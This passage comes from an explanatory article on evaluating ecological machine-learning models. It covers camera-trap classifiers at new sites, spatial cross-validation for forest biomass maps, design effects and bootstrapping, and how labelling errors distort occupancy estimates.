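where the second sum runs over pairs of sites *d* and *e*, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. It pushes the network towards features that look statistically alike at every site, which should remove information about the scenery.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) separates the features, φ, from the final step that turns them into a name, *w*. It looks for features that allow one final step to be the best possible at every site:

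minimise Σ R_d(w∘φ), where *w* also minimises R_d(w∘φ) at each training site *d* separately

In practice, training uses a penalty in place of this strict condition. If a feature predicts "pig" at one site and "deer" at another, no single *w* can use it optimally at both, so training should drop the feature.

These methods can fail in the earlier invented example, where the stream had mostly pigs and the ridge mostly deer. Using the scenery raised accuracy at both cameras, so training with Group DRO would reinforce the shortcut. IRM would not penalise it either, because the rule "pig by the stream, deer on the ridge" is the best available at both cameras. CORAL would penalise features that describe the scenery, but it would also penalise features that separate pigs from deer, because the different mix of animals makes their averages differ between the two sites. More cameras would help if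 some stood by streams with mostly deer.

### Little or no gain over ordinary training

Koh and colleagues ran all four methods on the iWildCam data, along with ordinary training in which each class had equal weight.

| Training method | Macro-F1, same site | Macro-F1, held-out sites | Gap | Accuracy, held-out sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.470 | 0.310 | 0.160 | 71.6% |
| Ordinary, classes weighted equally | 0.422 | 0.262 | 0.160 | 68.8% |
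| CORAL | 0.435 | 0.328 | 0.107 | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 0.375 | 0.239 | 0.136 | 72.7% |
| IRM | 0.224 | 0.151 | 0.073 | 59.8% |

IRM had the smallest gap because it performed poorly everywhere, so a small gap alone doesn't justify choosing a method. Only CORAL beat ordinary training at the test cameras. Its lead of 0.018 is small given that the three runs of ordinary training had a standard deviation of 0.013, and CORAL scored slightly lower than ordinary training at the validation cameras (0.370 against 0.374).

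The comparison somewhat favours ordinary training. Koh and colleagues tuned the learning rate and similar settings for it, then reused them for the other methods, adjusting only the strength of the CORAL and IRM penalties. They also suspect the usual estimate of the IRM penalty is biased when sites have few pictures.

CORAL and IRM scored below ordinary training even at the training cameras. This fits a hypothesis in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) that a penalty can keep training from reducing ordinary errors as far as it otherwise would, which hurts performance at both old and new sites. The paper's method reduces the penalty only where this does not raise the average training loss.

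Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) found much the same result in a larger comparison with more even tuning, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. They tested ordinary training and eight alternatives on seven image collections, including the desert camera pictures. They tried 20 combinations of settings for each method and test site, repeated the whole study three times, and trained 45,900 networks in all. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% at held-out sites, and the best alternative, CORAL, averaged 67.2%. No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of the three ways they used to choose settings. They credit ordinary training's strong results to a larger network, careful tuning and random changes to the training pictures, such as different crops and colours.

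Despite these results, such methods could still help on a particular problem. A penalty of this kind clearly helped the mosquito classifier, where it acted only on a small part of the system and could not damage what the large sound network had already learned.

### How well same-site scores predict held-out ones

If better same-site scores reliably meant better held-out scores, a project could choose a classifier without testing it anywhere new. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, examined this idea with about 3,000 trained models on several kinds of data. They plotted each model's score on familiar data against its score on shifted data, after converting both with the probit function, Φ⁻¹. This function gives the point on a standard bell curve below which a given share of the area lies, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. On many collections, the points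 fell close to a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(held-out score) ≈ *a* × Φ⁻¹(same-site score) + *b*

The line accounted for over 98% of the variation in models' scores on satellite pictures from later years. On iWildCam, where Miller and colleagues used macro-F1, it accounted for 88% of the variation among 66 models first trained on ImageNet and 54% among 63 models trained from scratch. The two groups followed different lines, so predicting a model's held-out score from its same-site score required knowing how the model had been trained.

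Miller and colleagues also derive a straight line from a simplified mathematical model. In the model, a change of site multiplies the useful signal by α and the noise by γ, and otherwise shifts the data in a random direction. The slope is then α ÷ γ. With a slope of 0.7, which they used in a simulation, a classifier with 90% accuracy falls to about 82% and one with 95% falls to about 88%, so the better one stays ahead. The derivation requires the shift to be unrelated to what the classifiers have learned, so it fails if the change affects features that some classifiers use more than others.

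The relation between same-site and held-out scores also depends on how researchers build the same-site test. The first version of the WILDS data shuffled pictures from the training cameras, so frames from one burst could land in both the training and test sets. When Miller and colleagues repeated their analysis on that version, the relation was far weaker. The pretrained models all had high same-site scores, but their held-out scores varied widely. Some training details also differed, but Miller and colleagues are confident that the split was the main cause. Leakage between training and test sets thus also makes the same-site score much less useful for ranking models.

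### When the better same-site score is the wrong choice

On one medical dataset, where the task was to spot tumours in tissue images, Miller and colleagues found hardly any relation between a model's accuracy at the training hospitals and its accuracy at a new one. Models that scored 95% at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) studied the same images more closely in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They retrained the last layer of each of ten networks many times, varying the random starting point and the length of training. They also used a method that pushes copies of a layer to rely on different features. Among versions of a single network, as accuracy at the training hospitals rose, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell. They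 also found inverse relations of varying strength in four of five other datasets. One of the clearest was in Waterbirds, which was made by altering the backgrounds of bird pictures.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed this downward slope because of the models those studies compared. When they kept only models trained for the same length of time and plotted all ten networks together, the slope disappeared.

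The example of the stream and the ridge helps reconcile the two studies. Let *c* be the share of pictures in which a classifier can recognise the animal. In a share *s* of the remaining pictures, it relies on the scenery, and in the others it guesses. The new site is the second stream, where 90% of the animals are deer.

same-site accuracy = c + (1 − c)(0.5 + 0.4s)

new-site accuracy = c + (1 − c)(0.5 − 0.4s)

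A higher *c* raises both scores, while a higher *s* raises the same-site score and lowers the new-stream score by the same amount. If the classifiers differ mainly in how well they recognise animals, the two scores will rise together, as Miller and colleagues found. If they differ mainly in how much they use the scenery, the classifier with the best same-site score will have the worst score at the new stream. This may be why, of the nine networks in the desert comparison, the one with the highest same-site accuracy on whole pictures had the lowest accuracy at the new camera.

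Errors in the labels can have a similar effect. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) proves that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can produce a large error on shifted data, and finds that the correlation between accuracy on the original data and on shifted data can turn negative. The iWildCam labels contain noise that might encourage shortcuts. Some ecologists label a whole burst of photos with one species, so an empty frame may carry the label "deer", which a network can fit only by using something other than the animal.

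### Choosing with pictures from the new site

How researchers choose a model's settings can affect its accuracy more than which training method they use. The table shows average accuracy at held-out desert cameras in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's study for each set of pictures they used to choose the settings.

| Pictures used to choose | Ordinary | CORAL | Group DRO | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back pictures from the training cameras | 47.2% | 46.4% | 47.0% | 47.9% |
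| Each training camera left out in turn | 46.2% | 48.1% | 42.5% | 44.0% |
| Labelled pictures from the test camera | 52.7% | 52.6% | 53.1% | 50.9% |

Using labelled pictures from the test camera to choose between classifiers raised the score of ordinary training by 5.5 points, although none of those pictures went into training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a fair way to compare algorithms, because a method meant for unseen sites should not need data from them. But a park that has a few labelled pictures from its new camera can use them to choose between classifiers.

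The evidence is mixed on how to choose a model without such pictures. Leaving out each training camera in turn imitates a move to a new site, but for ordinary training it did slightly worse than using held-back pictures from the training cameras. In WILDS, Koh and colleagues got a held-out macro-F1 of 0.310 when they chose on the 32 validation cameras and 0.298 when they chose on the training cameras. They suggest that choosing on new sites may work better in WILDS because it has many more sites.

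### The same camera, months later

Even when cameras stay in place, the seasons, vegetation and animals around them change. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, from March 2026, uses a benchmark called StreamTrap to measure how these changes affect classifiers. It covers 546 cameras from 17 public collections, each with more than 1,000 pictures taken over at least six months. The researchers divided each camera's record into periods of about 30 days, merging periods with few pictures. After each period, they updated a classifier with all the labelled pictures so far, then tested it on the next period.

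The researchers started with BioCLIP 2, a general model that can name more than 800,000 species, and gave it the list of species expected at each camera. Without local training, the model had a balanced accuracy above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at another 162. They then compared several kinds of local training at 20 cameras chosen to cover this range.

| Model | Average balanced accuracy |
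|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2 without local training | 75.8% |
| Ordinary training on all past pictures | 53.2% |
| Adjusted training on all past pictures | 82.2% |
| Adjusted training on pictures from all periods, including later ones | 90.4% |

Ordinary training on past pictures made the model worse at each of the 20 cameras. Change over time was only part of the reason. At 214 of the full set of 546 cameras, ordinary training did worse than no local training even when it used pictures from every period. Most cameras photograph a few species again and again. On average, the two most common species supplied about 71% of a camera's pictures, while the two rarest had about 49 pictures. A network trained on such data can improve on the common species while losing much of its ability to recognize the others.

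The adjusted training makes two changes. It leaves the model's original values fixed and trains a small set of additions, a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It also changes the loss to allow for the number of training pictures, *n_c*, of each species *c*:

loss = −log(n_y e^(z_y) ÷ Σ n_c e^(z_c))

Here *z* is the network's raw score for a species and *y* is the correct species. The counts favor common species during training, so the network is less likely to learn that preference in its raw scores. After training, the classifier uses only the raw scores. In a test on 20 cameras, each change alone added less than one point, but together they helped substantially. According to the paper, the adjusted model consistently beat BioCLIP 2 without local training, but the paper's table shows that it did better at 15 of the 20 cameras and worse at five.

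The remaining difference between 82.2% and 90.4% gives a rough idea of the cost of not having pictures from the future. The paper attributes it mainly to changes between periods, though the higher score also comes from a larger training set. To measure changes in the animals, the researchers add up the differences in each species' share of the pictures from one period to the next:

change = Σ |p_c(next period) − p_c(this period)|

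The result is 0 if the species mix stays the same and 2 if every species is replaced by a different one. Averaged over time, it was 0.12 at one example camera and 0.77 at another. At the second camera, the species that became more common from one period to the next increased their combined share of the pictures by about 39 percentage points on average.

Results from eight cameras with more than a year of pictures suggest that a small amount of local training can be worse than none. The researchers stopped updating the model at different points and tested it on the periods that followed. Accuracy was 76.2% with no updates, 73.1% after updates from the first quarter of the periods, 77.8% after half and 82.7% after three quarters. These figures are not strictly comparable, because later stopping points leave fewer periods for testing.

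The researchers also tried to predict from unlabelled pictures whether updating the model would help. One rule used the model's confidence and another used its features, but neither did much better than guessing. A perfect rule would have raised accuracy by about 11%. Confidence also only moderately predicted how well BioCLIP 2 would do at a new camera, so staff still need to label some pictures to check whether the model works there.

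## Maps of forest biomass: the dispute over how to hold out data

Camera-trap researchers broadly agree that a classifier meant for new sites needs a test at sites held out of training. Ecologists who map forests have long disagreed about the equivalent rule, because a test on held-out regions can make a map look less accurate than it is. Both sides have run simulations in which they know the map's true accuracy, and these show when each kind of test misjudges that accuracy.

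### Two scores for one model

Above-ground biomass is the dry weight of the living trees on a piece of land, and researchers use it to estimate how much carbon a forest holds. Field teams can measure trees only in sample plots. To map the rest of the forest, researchers train a model to predict biomass from satellite images, climate and terrain. Two such maps of the tropics had good reported accuracy but showed opposite regional patterns in central Africa. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models* (2020), Ploton, Mortier and colleagues argued that the usual way of testing such maps hides their errors, and built a similar model to show how.

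Their data came from logging concessions in five countries and covered 11.8 million trees in more than 190,000 plots. The team averaged the plots within squares one kilometre wide and kept 28,225 squares that had stable forest and at least three plots. They then trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on nine satellite variables and 27 variables describing climate, terrain and soil.

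Ploton and colleagues tested the model by cross-validation. They split the data into groups called folds, trained the model on all the folds but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this until every fold had served as the test. In the first test, they assigned squares to ten folds at random. In the second, they grouped neighbouring squares into 44 clusters, each up to 150 km across, and used each cluster as a fold.

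| Test | R² | Typical error, tonnes per hectare |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random folds | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| 44 spatial clusters | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Spatial clusters, always predicting the training average | | 82.0 |

R² here is the squared correlation between predicted and measured biomass, so 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is none. In the random test, the model appeared to explain more than half of the variation. In the spatial test, its typical error was only about 5% lower than if it had ignored all 36 variables and always predicted the average.

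A third test measured how accuracy depends on distance from the training data. For each of 1,000 test squares, the team removed all training squares within a certain radius and retrained the model, increasing the radius from 0 to 150 km in 10 km steps. With no squares removed, R² was 0.50. It fell to about 0.15 at 50 km and to nearly zero beyond 100 km.

### Why a neighbour makes an easy test

Forests near each other tend to have similar soil, climate and history, and so similar biomass. Statisticians call this spatial autocorrelation and measure it with a variogram:

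γ(h) = ½ × average of (z_i − z_j)² over pairs of places a distance *h* apart

Here *z* is the biomass at each place. The formula's value is low for close neighbours, rises with distance, and levels off once places are too far apart for distance to affect how alike they are. In central Africa, that happened at about 120 km. With a random split, most test squares have many training squares well within that distance, so a model can do well by predicting roughly the biomass of each square's neighbours.

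Ploton and colleagues found good evidence that their model did this. A model given only each square's coordinates did about as well as the full model at every radius. They also trained a model to predict the coordinates from the satellite and environmental variables, and its typical error was about 25 km. A model could therefore infer a square's approximate location from these variables, much as it could infer which camera took a picture from the scenery.

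A common check looks for spatial patterns in a model's residuals, the differences between its predictions and the measurements. This check would have missed the problem, because the model had already fitted the pattern, leaving none in its residuals in the random test. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, describe how such patterns can mislead biologists as well as mapmakers. Suppose a lizard species spread gradually through a chain of islands from a single source. Neighbouring islands will have similar lizard populations and similar climates, so a model will use climate to predict the lizards even if climate doesn't affect them.

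### Building a blocked test

Roberts and colleagues recommend keeping related observations together in blocks, and give a procedure with five steps:

1. Measure how far the dependence extends in the raw data, for instance with a variogram.
2. Decide what the model will have to predict, such as new places, later years, other animals, or conditions unlike any in the training data.
3. Draw blocks to match that purpose. A model for new places needs blocks of land, and a model for new herds needs whole herds. Then assign the blocks to folds.
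4. Run the cross-validation, keeping each block entirely in training or entirely in the test.
5. Train a final model on all the data and report the error from step 4, which will probably be slightly too high because the final model has more data. Alternatively, keep the models from all the folds and average their predictions.

The main difficulty is choosing the block size. If blocks are too small, many test points still have close neighbours in the next block. In simulations on 100 artificial landscapes, residuals were correlated up to about ten grid cells apart, and blocks had to be substantially larger than that to estimate the error well. If blocks are too large, one may contain all of a region's mountains, and the model has to predict mountain forest without having seen any. Researchers can reduce this risk by spreading each fold's blocks over the region in a checkerboard pattern, or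 by trying many random assignments of blocks to folds and keeping the one whose folds are most alike.

The clusters in central Africa were slightly wider than the 120 km over which biomass was correlated. They may still have been too small, because the model's R² of 0.14 is close to its R² with a gap of only 50 km.

Blocks should sometimes be based on something other than distance. Roberts and colleagues modelled habitat use by 43 elk with satellite collars. The model looked excellent when they split the recorded positions at random, but its score fell when they held out whole animals. It fell no further when they held out groups of animals whose ranges did not overlap, so a split by individual was strict enough. Researchers using camera traps could make the same comparison to find out whether holding out single cameras is enough or they need to hold out groups of neighbouring ones.

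### The case against blocked tests

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, object that a blocked test measures the wrong thing. A finished map has a definite accuracy. If it has *N* squares, with predicted biomass *ẑ* and true biomass *z*, its mean squared error is

MSE = (1/N) Σ (ẑ_i − z_i)²

and its typical error is the square root of that. Nobody can visit every square, but a team can draw some at random and measure those. This is a probability sample, meaning that every square has a known chance of selection above zero. When the chances are equal, the average squared error in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the average over the map. Some of the chosen squares will be close to training plots, but that is no problem, because they will on average make up the same share of the sample as of the map.

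Cross-validation has no such guarantee. In an invented example, a model has a typical error of 50 tonnes per hectare near its training plots and 80 elsewhere. The plots are all close together, so random cross-validation gives about 50, and a test that keeps training and test plots well apart gives about 80. If a fifth of the map is near a plot, its true typical error is

√(0.2 × 50² + 0.8 × 80²) = 75

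If four fifths of the map is near a plot, the true error is 57. The two cross-validation scores stay at 50 and 80 in both cases, because neither test uses the locations of the map's squares.

Wadoux and colleagues tested the methods on a 928 by 1,642 km area of the Amazon basin. They treated an existing biomass map as the truth, so they could calculate the exact error of any model. They drew 500 training squares on a regular grid, at random or in clusters, and repeated each design 500 times. The probability sample gave unbiased estimates with little variation. Random cross-validation was nearly unbiased for the grid and the random squares but too optimistic for the clusters. The two spatial methods, which used the same procedure as Ploton and colleagues, were too pessimistic in all three cases.

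This result weakens the African study less than the paper's title suggests. The African plots are clustered in logging concessions with large unsampled areas between them, and Wadoux and colleagues found random cross-validation too optimistic for clustered data. The R² of 0.53 is therefore probably too high for a map of the whole region, while the 0.14 may be too low, since parts of the region lie close to a plot. These doubts about the R² values don't affect the comparison with the coordinates-only model, which did about as well as the full model whether or not the nearby squares had been removed.

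### Matching the test to the map

A probability sample settles the question, but few projects have one. Much of a tropical forest is expensive or impossible to reach. *Europe-wide maps of biomass density based on satellite remote sensing data* notes that even in Europe, biomass maps usually have to rely on measurements others made for other purposes, because countries run their forest inventories differently and mostly restrict access to the data.

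*Nearest neighbour distance matching leave-one-out cross-validation for map validation* (Mila, Mateu and colleagues, 2022) offered a compromise. Its method measures how far each square of the map is from its nearest training plot, then arranges the cross-validation so that test plots are at similar distances from the plots used for training. The tests therefore get harder as more of the map lies far from any training plot.

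The original method tests one plot at a time, which is slow for large data sets. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, developed a version that uses folds. Let *G_map(r)* be the share of map squares within distance *r* of a training plot, and *G_test(r)* the share of test plots within that distance of a plot used for training. The mismatch between them is the area between the two curves:

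W = ∫ |G_test(r) − G_map(r)| dr

The software checks whether the plots are more bunched than the map requires. If not, it uses ordinary random folds. If so, it groups the plots into clusters of many sizes, combines the clusters into folds, and keeps the set of folds with the smallest *W*. With 4,000 strongly clustered plots, this method cut computing time from 4.8 days to 1.2 minutes. In simulations on the Iberian Peninsula, it gave reasonably accurate estimates for every arrangement of plots, and the estimates were better when *W* was smaller.

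Researchers can also keep the same folds and weight the results. If 90% of the test plots are near training plots but only 20% of the map is, each result from a nearby plot gets a weight of 0.2 ÷ 0.9 and each result from a remote plot gets 0.8 ÷ 0.1. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) proposes such a method. De Bruin, Brus and colleagues, who are among the critics of blocking, had earlier weighted results by how densely each area had been sampled, in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (2022). Their method considerably over- or underestimated accuracy for some arrangements of plots.

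In *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) reran the Amazon simulation with two more arrangements of plots. Distance matching was reliable for random, unevenly spread and clustered plots. When all the plots lay outside the mapped region, every form of cross-validation, including blocked cross-validation, overestimated the map's accuracy. Linnenbrink and Meyer helped develop distance matching, so an independent comparison would be useful, though they did report their own method's failure in a new region.

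Much of the dispute comes from treating these designs as rival estimates of one quantity, when they estimate different ones.

| Design | What its score estimates |
|---|---|
| Random folds | Error at places about as close to the training plots as those plots are to one another |
| Spatial blocks or buffers | Error at places a chosen distance from any training plot |
| Distance-matched or weighted folds | Average error over one particular map, if some plots are as isolated as the map's remote squares |
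| Probability sample | Average error over one particular map, without bias |

### Where a score applies

The average error over a map can hide large areas where the model's predictions are guesses. In *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) proposed a way to mark these areas. They define a model's area of applicability as the area where its cross-validation error holds on average.

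Their method compares conditions rather than locations. It puts all the variables on a common scale and multiplies each by its importance in the model, so that differences in an important variable count for more. For a new place *k*, it finds the distance *d_k* to the most similar training point, measured across all the variables, and divides it by *d̄*, the mean distance between training points:

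dissimilarity index = d_k ÷ d̄

In their example, the nearest training point is 2.46 away and the mean distance between training points is 2.29, so the index is 1.07. The new place differs more from its closest match than training points differ from each other on average.

The threshold comes from the cross-validation. Each training point gets its own index, based on the nearest training point in a different fold. The 2020 preprint sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of these values, and places above it fall outside the area of applicability. Meyer and Pebesma chose this threshold because, over 972 simulated mapping tasks, the error inside the area was on average almost equal to the cross-validation error. In one task, with values between 0 and 1, the cross-validation error was 0.08, while the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it.

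The area where an error estimate applies depends on how the researchers split the data. In a simulation with 500 training points in 50 clusters, random cross-validation gave an estimated error of 0.021, and holding out whole clusters gave 0.039. The true errors inside the corresponding areas were 0.024 and 0.043, so each estimate was roughly right for its own area, but the area for random cross-validation was much smaller. An optimistic estimate can therefore be accurate if people apply it only to places very similar to the training data.

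The index can't detect a difference that the variables don't record. Two forests may have the same climate, terrain and satellite reflectance but different biomass because loggers cleared one of them decades ago, and the index would be close to zero for both. The African study suggests that such differences can matter, because Ploton and colleagues used only test squares whose conditions stayed within the range of the remaining training data, and the model still failed beyond 100 km. Their range check was looser than the dissimilarity index, so the study didn't test the index directly.

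The index also does not account for how many training points are nearby, so a single unusual plot can bring a whole type of forest into the area. A high value means that the cross-validation gives no information about a prediction, which may still be correct. In all 972 simulations, the variables largely determined the answer, so unfamiliar conditions were the main source of error. Meyer and Pebesma expect the index to track errors less closely when the variables predict poorly. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes software that offers both this method and distance matching.

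### How much evidence 10,000 pictures contain

Similarity between neighbouring samples also makes a test less precise than one with the same number of independent samples. If a classifier mistakes one fox for a cat at a dark, overgrown camera site, it will probably make the same mistake with the next fox there, so the second picture adds little information.

Suppose a test has *m* pictures from each camera, and any two results from the same camera have a correlation of ρ. If each result has variance σ², the variance of a camera's total is mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². With independent pictures it would be only mσ². The ratio between the two is the design effect:

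design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 100 pictures from each of 100 cameras and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8. The 10,000 pictures carry as much information as 10,000 ÷ 20.8, or about 480, independent ones. If the classifier got 90% of them right, ignoring the cameras would give a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, when the correct margin is about 2.7 points.

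Labelling more pictures from the same cameras barely helps. Even with unlimited pictures, 100 cameras can provide no more information than 100 ÷ 0.2, or 500, independent pictures. With only ten pictures per camera, the design effect is 2.8, so the 1,000 pictures are worth about 357 independent ones. That is about three quarters of the information in the original 10,000 pictures, for a tenth of the labelling. Spreading the original 10,000 pictures over 1,000 cameras would make them worth about 3,570. The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI models that use many variations of a few scenarios.

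A park with 200 cameras could combine this with the advice of Wadoux and colleagues by drawing 50 cameras at random and labelling a few randomly chosen pictures from each. That would give it a probability sample of its own sites.

### Resampling whole sites

The formula assumes that every camera supplies the same number of pictures and that the correlation is the same everywhere. Real projects rarely meet either condition, so researchers often estimate the margin of error by resampling, or bootstrapping. For a test with 100 cameras, they draw 100 cameras at random, putting each one back after it is drawn, so some appear more than once and others not at all. They then calculate the score on all the pictures from the drawn cameras, counting a camera's pictures once for each time it was drawn. They repeat this perhaps 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.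 Drawing single pictures instead of cameras would treat the pictures as independent and make the range too narrow.

*From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* used this method to compare classifiers in Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, resampling 5,632 groups of pictures 1,000 times. DeepFaune-SSA's accuracy was 90.1%, with a range of 89.4% to 90.8%, and SpeciesNet's was 53.0%, with a range of 50.3% to 55.7%. If all 27,678 pictures had been independent, the ranges would have been about half as wide for DeepFaune-SSA and less than a quarter as wide for SpeciesNet. This implies design effects of about 4 and 21, which means the pictures gave about as much precision as 7,000 independent ones for DeepFaune-SSA and 1,300 for SpeciesNet. The effect was larger for SpeciesNet because its errors clustered more strongly by site.

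The groups were camera sites in two of the collections and sequences of pictures in the Namibian one, which does not identify its sites. Several sequences may come from one camera, which probably makes the ranges somewhat too narrow.

Resampling also works poorly with very few sites, such as the nine held-out cameras in the 2018 desert study. It can only redraw sites already in the test, so the resulting range does not apply to new regions.

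## From labels to animal populations: when classification errors change the ecological answer

Ecologists use thousands of labels at once to estimate where a species lives, whether it is declining and which habitats it avoids, so they rarely need to know what is in any one picture. The effect of wrong labels on an estimate depends on the kind of error, so many may leave it almost unchanged but a few of the wrong kind can nearly double it.

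### Occupancy forgives missed animals but not false ones

Occupancy is the share of sites that a species uses. A camera can miss an animal that visits its site, so the share of cameras that photographed the species underestimates occupancy. *A comparison of statistical methods for deriving occupancy estimates* explains that researchers use repeat observations at each site to estimate the chance of detecting the species, and then its occupancy.

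Suppose each camera's record covers *K* weeks. The species uses a share ψ of the sites, and at each of those sites the camera records it in any given week with probability *p*. The probability of a particular record with detections in *y* of the weeks is

ψ p^y (1 − p)^(K − y), if *y* is at least 1

ψ (1 − p)^K + (1 − ψ), if *y* is 0

The second line has two terms because an empty record can mean either that the camera missed the species every week or that the species does not use the site. The software looks for the values of ψ and *p* that make the actual records most probable.

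In an invented example, 100 cameras run for eight weeks, and a species uses 20 of the sites, with a 30% chance of being detected at each one in any week. About 19 cameras record the species, and the model estimates that it uses 20 sites. If a classifier then misses a fifth of the weekly records, about 18 cameras record the species, but the estimate stays at 20 on average because the model estimates the lower detection chance from the gaps in the records and corrects for it.

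The formula has no term for false records. Suppose the classifier has a 2% chance each week of reporting the species at a site the species doesn't use. About 12 of the 80 unused sites will then have at least one false record, which brings the total number of cameras with records to 31. The fitted model gives 36, even further from the truth, because scattered single records look like signs of an animal that is present but hard to detect. If each camera takes 100 pictures a week, one false label in every 5,000 pictures is enough to produce that 2% chance.

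The same error rate inflates the estimate for a common species much less. If the species used 80 of the 100 sites, the estimate would be 84, because only the other 20 sites could be wrongly counted as used.

McKibben, in *Linking camera‐trap data to taxonomy*, therefore recommends requiring higher confidence in identifications for occupancy studies. Standard methods can account for records lost by leaving out doubtful photographs, but a false record will probably lead to a wrong conclusion. Statisticians have also developed models that allow for false positives, such as the one in *A classification‐occupancy model based on automatically identified species data*.

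### Where automated labels gave nearly the same answer

Whytock and colleagues (2021) tested a classifier for 26 Central African species at 227 camera stations that were independent of its training data. According to Alsini, the classifier's labels and expert labels gave matching results for the number of species and their hours of activity. Occupancy results also matched for three of the four species the team examined closely, but were uncorrelated for the fourth, the chimpanzee.

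In 2026, Thornton and colleagues ran a larger test with about 3.8 million pictures from 1,227 cameras in Washington state, Glacier National Park in Montana and the Maya Biosphere Reserve in Guatemala. MegaDetector found the animals and SpeciesNet named them, with no human review. The team then fitted the same occupancy models to these labels and to expert ones. In each region, the two sets of occupancy estimates differed by an average of 0.03 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1, across the 16 to 19 species compared. Between 83% and 94% of environmental effects, such as whether a species becomes more common at higher elevations, had the same direction in both sets of models.

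Washington State University's *AI Cuts Wildlife Tracking Time from Months to Days* (2026) reports that a team of students usually needs six or seven months, and sometimes a year, to label such a collection, while the software needs a few days. The Applied Ecologist's *Review of camera trap images by artificial intelligence produce accurate models* (2026), a summary of the study, predicts that national and international monitoring programmes will benefit most.

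A difference of 0.05 matters little for a species found at 60% of sites, but it is half the total for one found at 10%. The disagreements were concentrated in rare species and species that look alike, as we would expect from the invented example. Dan Morris of Google, a co-author, helped create SpeciesNet, so a test by an unconnected team would be useful. Another paper, *Trade-off between deep learning for species identification and inference about predator-prey co-occurrence*, provides some support, reporting that a classifier of only average quality led to similar conclusions about which species occur together.

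### Three desert species, and estimates up to 166% too high

*Efficacy of machine learning image classification for automated occupancy-based monitoring* (Lonsinger, Dart and colleagues, 2023) reports a very different result for black-tailed jackrabbits, kit foxes and pronghorns in the deserts of the western United States. The team labelled the same pictures in seven ways and treated the labels from two human reviewers as the closest to the truth. One automated method used the network that Tabak and colleagues built from 18 American studies, and another used the same network after further training on regional pictures.

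Alsini reports accuracy between 82.1% and 95.6% for automated methods on a collection of 388,108 pictures. Yet the occupancy estimates from these methods ranged from 33% too low to 166% too high. For a species that uses 30% of sites, the estimates would range from 20% to 80%. The automated labels also led to wrong conclusions about which landscape features mattered and in which direction.

The main difference from the three-region study seems to be the false-positive rate, which ranged from 10.2% to 87.9% in the desert. The three-region estimates held up at rates of up to about 20%. "False-positive rate" can mean either the share of pictures without a species that wrongly receive its name, or the share of a species' labels that are wrong. The desert figures must be closer to the second, because a classifier that put one species' name on 87.9% of the pictures without it could not have been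 so accurate overall.

Empty frames help explain how accurate software can produce so many false labels. If 95% of the desert pictures were empty and the classifier labeled 1% of those as jackrabbits, it would add about 3,700 false jackrabbit records, potentially at sites that jackrabbits never use. In the three-region study, MegaDetector removed most empty frames before SpeciesNet classified the images. But SpeciesNet is also a newer classifier trained on far more data, so we can't tell from the comparison how much any one difference mattered.

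False positives do not readily explain the estimates that were too low. The classifier may have missed a species every week at certain cameras, perhaps because of their angle or background. The model would treat those sites as unused, since it assumes that a species is about equally easy to detect wherever it occurs.

Accepting only labels with at least 95% confidence did not consistently help. But when software only discarded empty pictures and one person named the animals in the rest, the estimates were reliable and the work fell by 97.7%.

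### Scores for pictures, events and measurements

Accuracy per picture can also mislead when ecologists want to count animals. In *The successes and pitfalls*, Maile, Duggan and Mousseau (2023) trained a detector on pictures from 45 locations in the Chernobyl Exclusion Zone, the closed area around the former nuclear power plant. Its accuracy on single images was 81.31%. They also applied it to 9,576 pictures from 12 randomly selected cameras and grouped the pictures into 114 events, each a visit by one animal or group. The detector got 58 events (50.88%) right.

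These two scores measure different things. An event counted as a success only if the detector found both the right species and the right number of animals. The pictures also came from the winter of 2016–17, about three years before the training pictures, though five of the 12 locations had supplied training pictures. The 30-point drop therefore reflects both a harder task and a change of time and place.

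People found 182 animals and the detector reported 232, or 27% more. It reported 128 red deer where there were 93, and three foxes where there were seven. Its total of 25 horses was correct, but errors can cancel out in a correct total. Miscounting a herd would not affect an occupancy study, but it could make an estimate of population size badly wrong.

Choosing the model with the best vision score may not help either. *Towards Application-Specific Evaluation of Vision Models* (Chan, Brookes and colleagues, 2025), the bird-flock study that O'Shea-Wheller and Murray cite, examined software that marks the positions of birds' body parts. The best-scoring models did not give the most accurate measurements.

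In a hypothetical example, a biologist uses software that marks two points on a bird's head, 20 millimetres apart, to work out which way the bird is facing. One model places both points 2 millimetres too far left, so the line between them still has the right direction. Another places one point 1 millimetre too far left and the other 1 millimetre too far right. Its average error is half as large, but the line between its points is off by almost six degrees.

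### Correcting a count with the wrong error rates

If ecologists know how often a classifier makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the totals. Let π be the true share of pictures that show a species, *s* the sensitivity (another word for recall), and *f* the false-positive rate in the first sense above, the share of other pictures that the classifier wrongly flags. The share of all pictures it flags is

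q = sπ + f(1 − π)

and solving for π gives

π = (q − f) ÷ (s − f)

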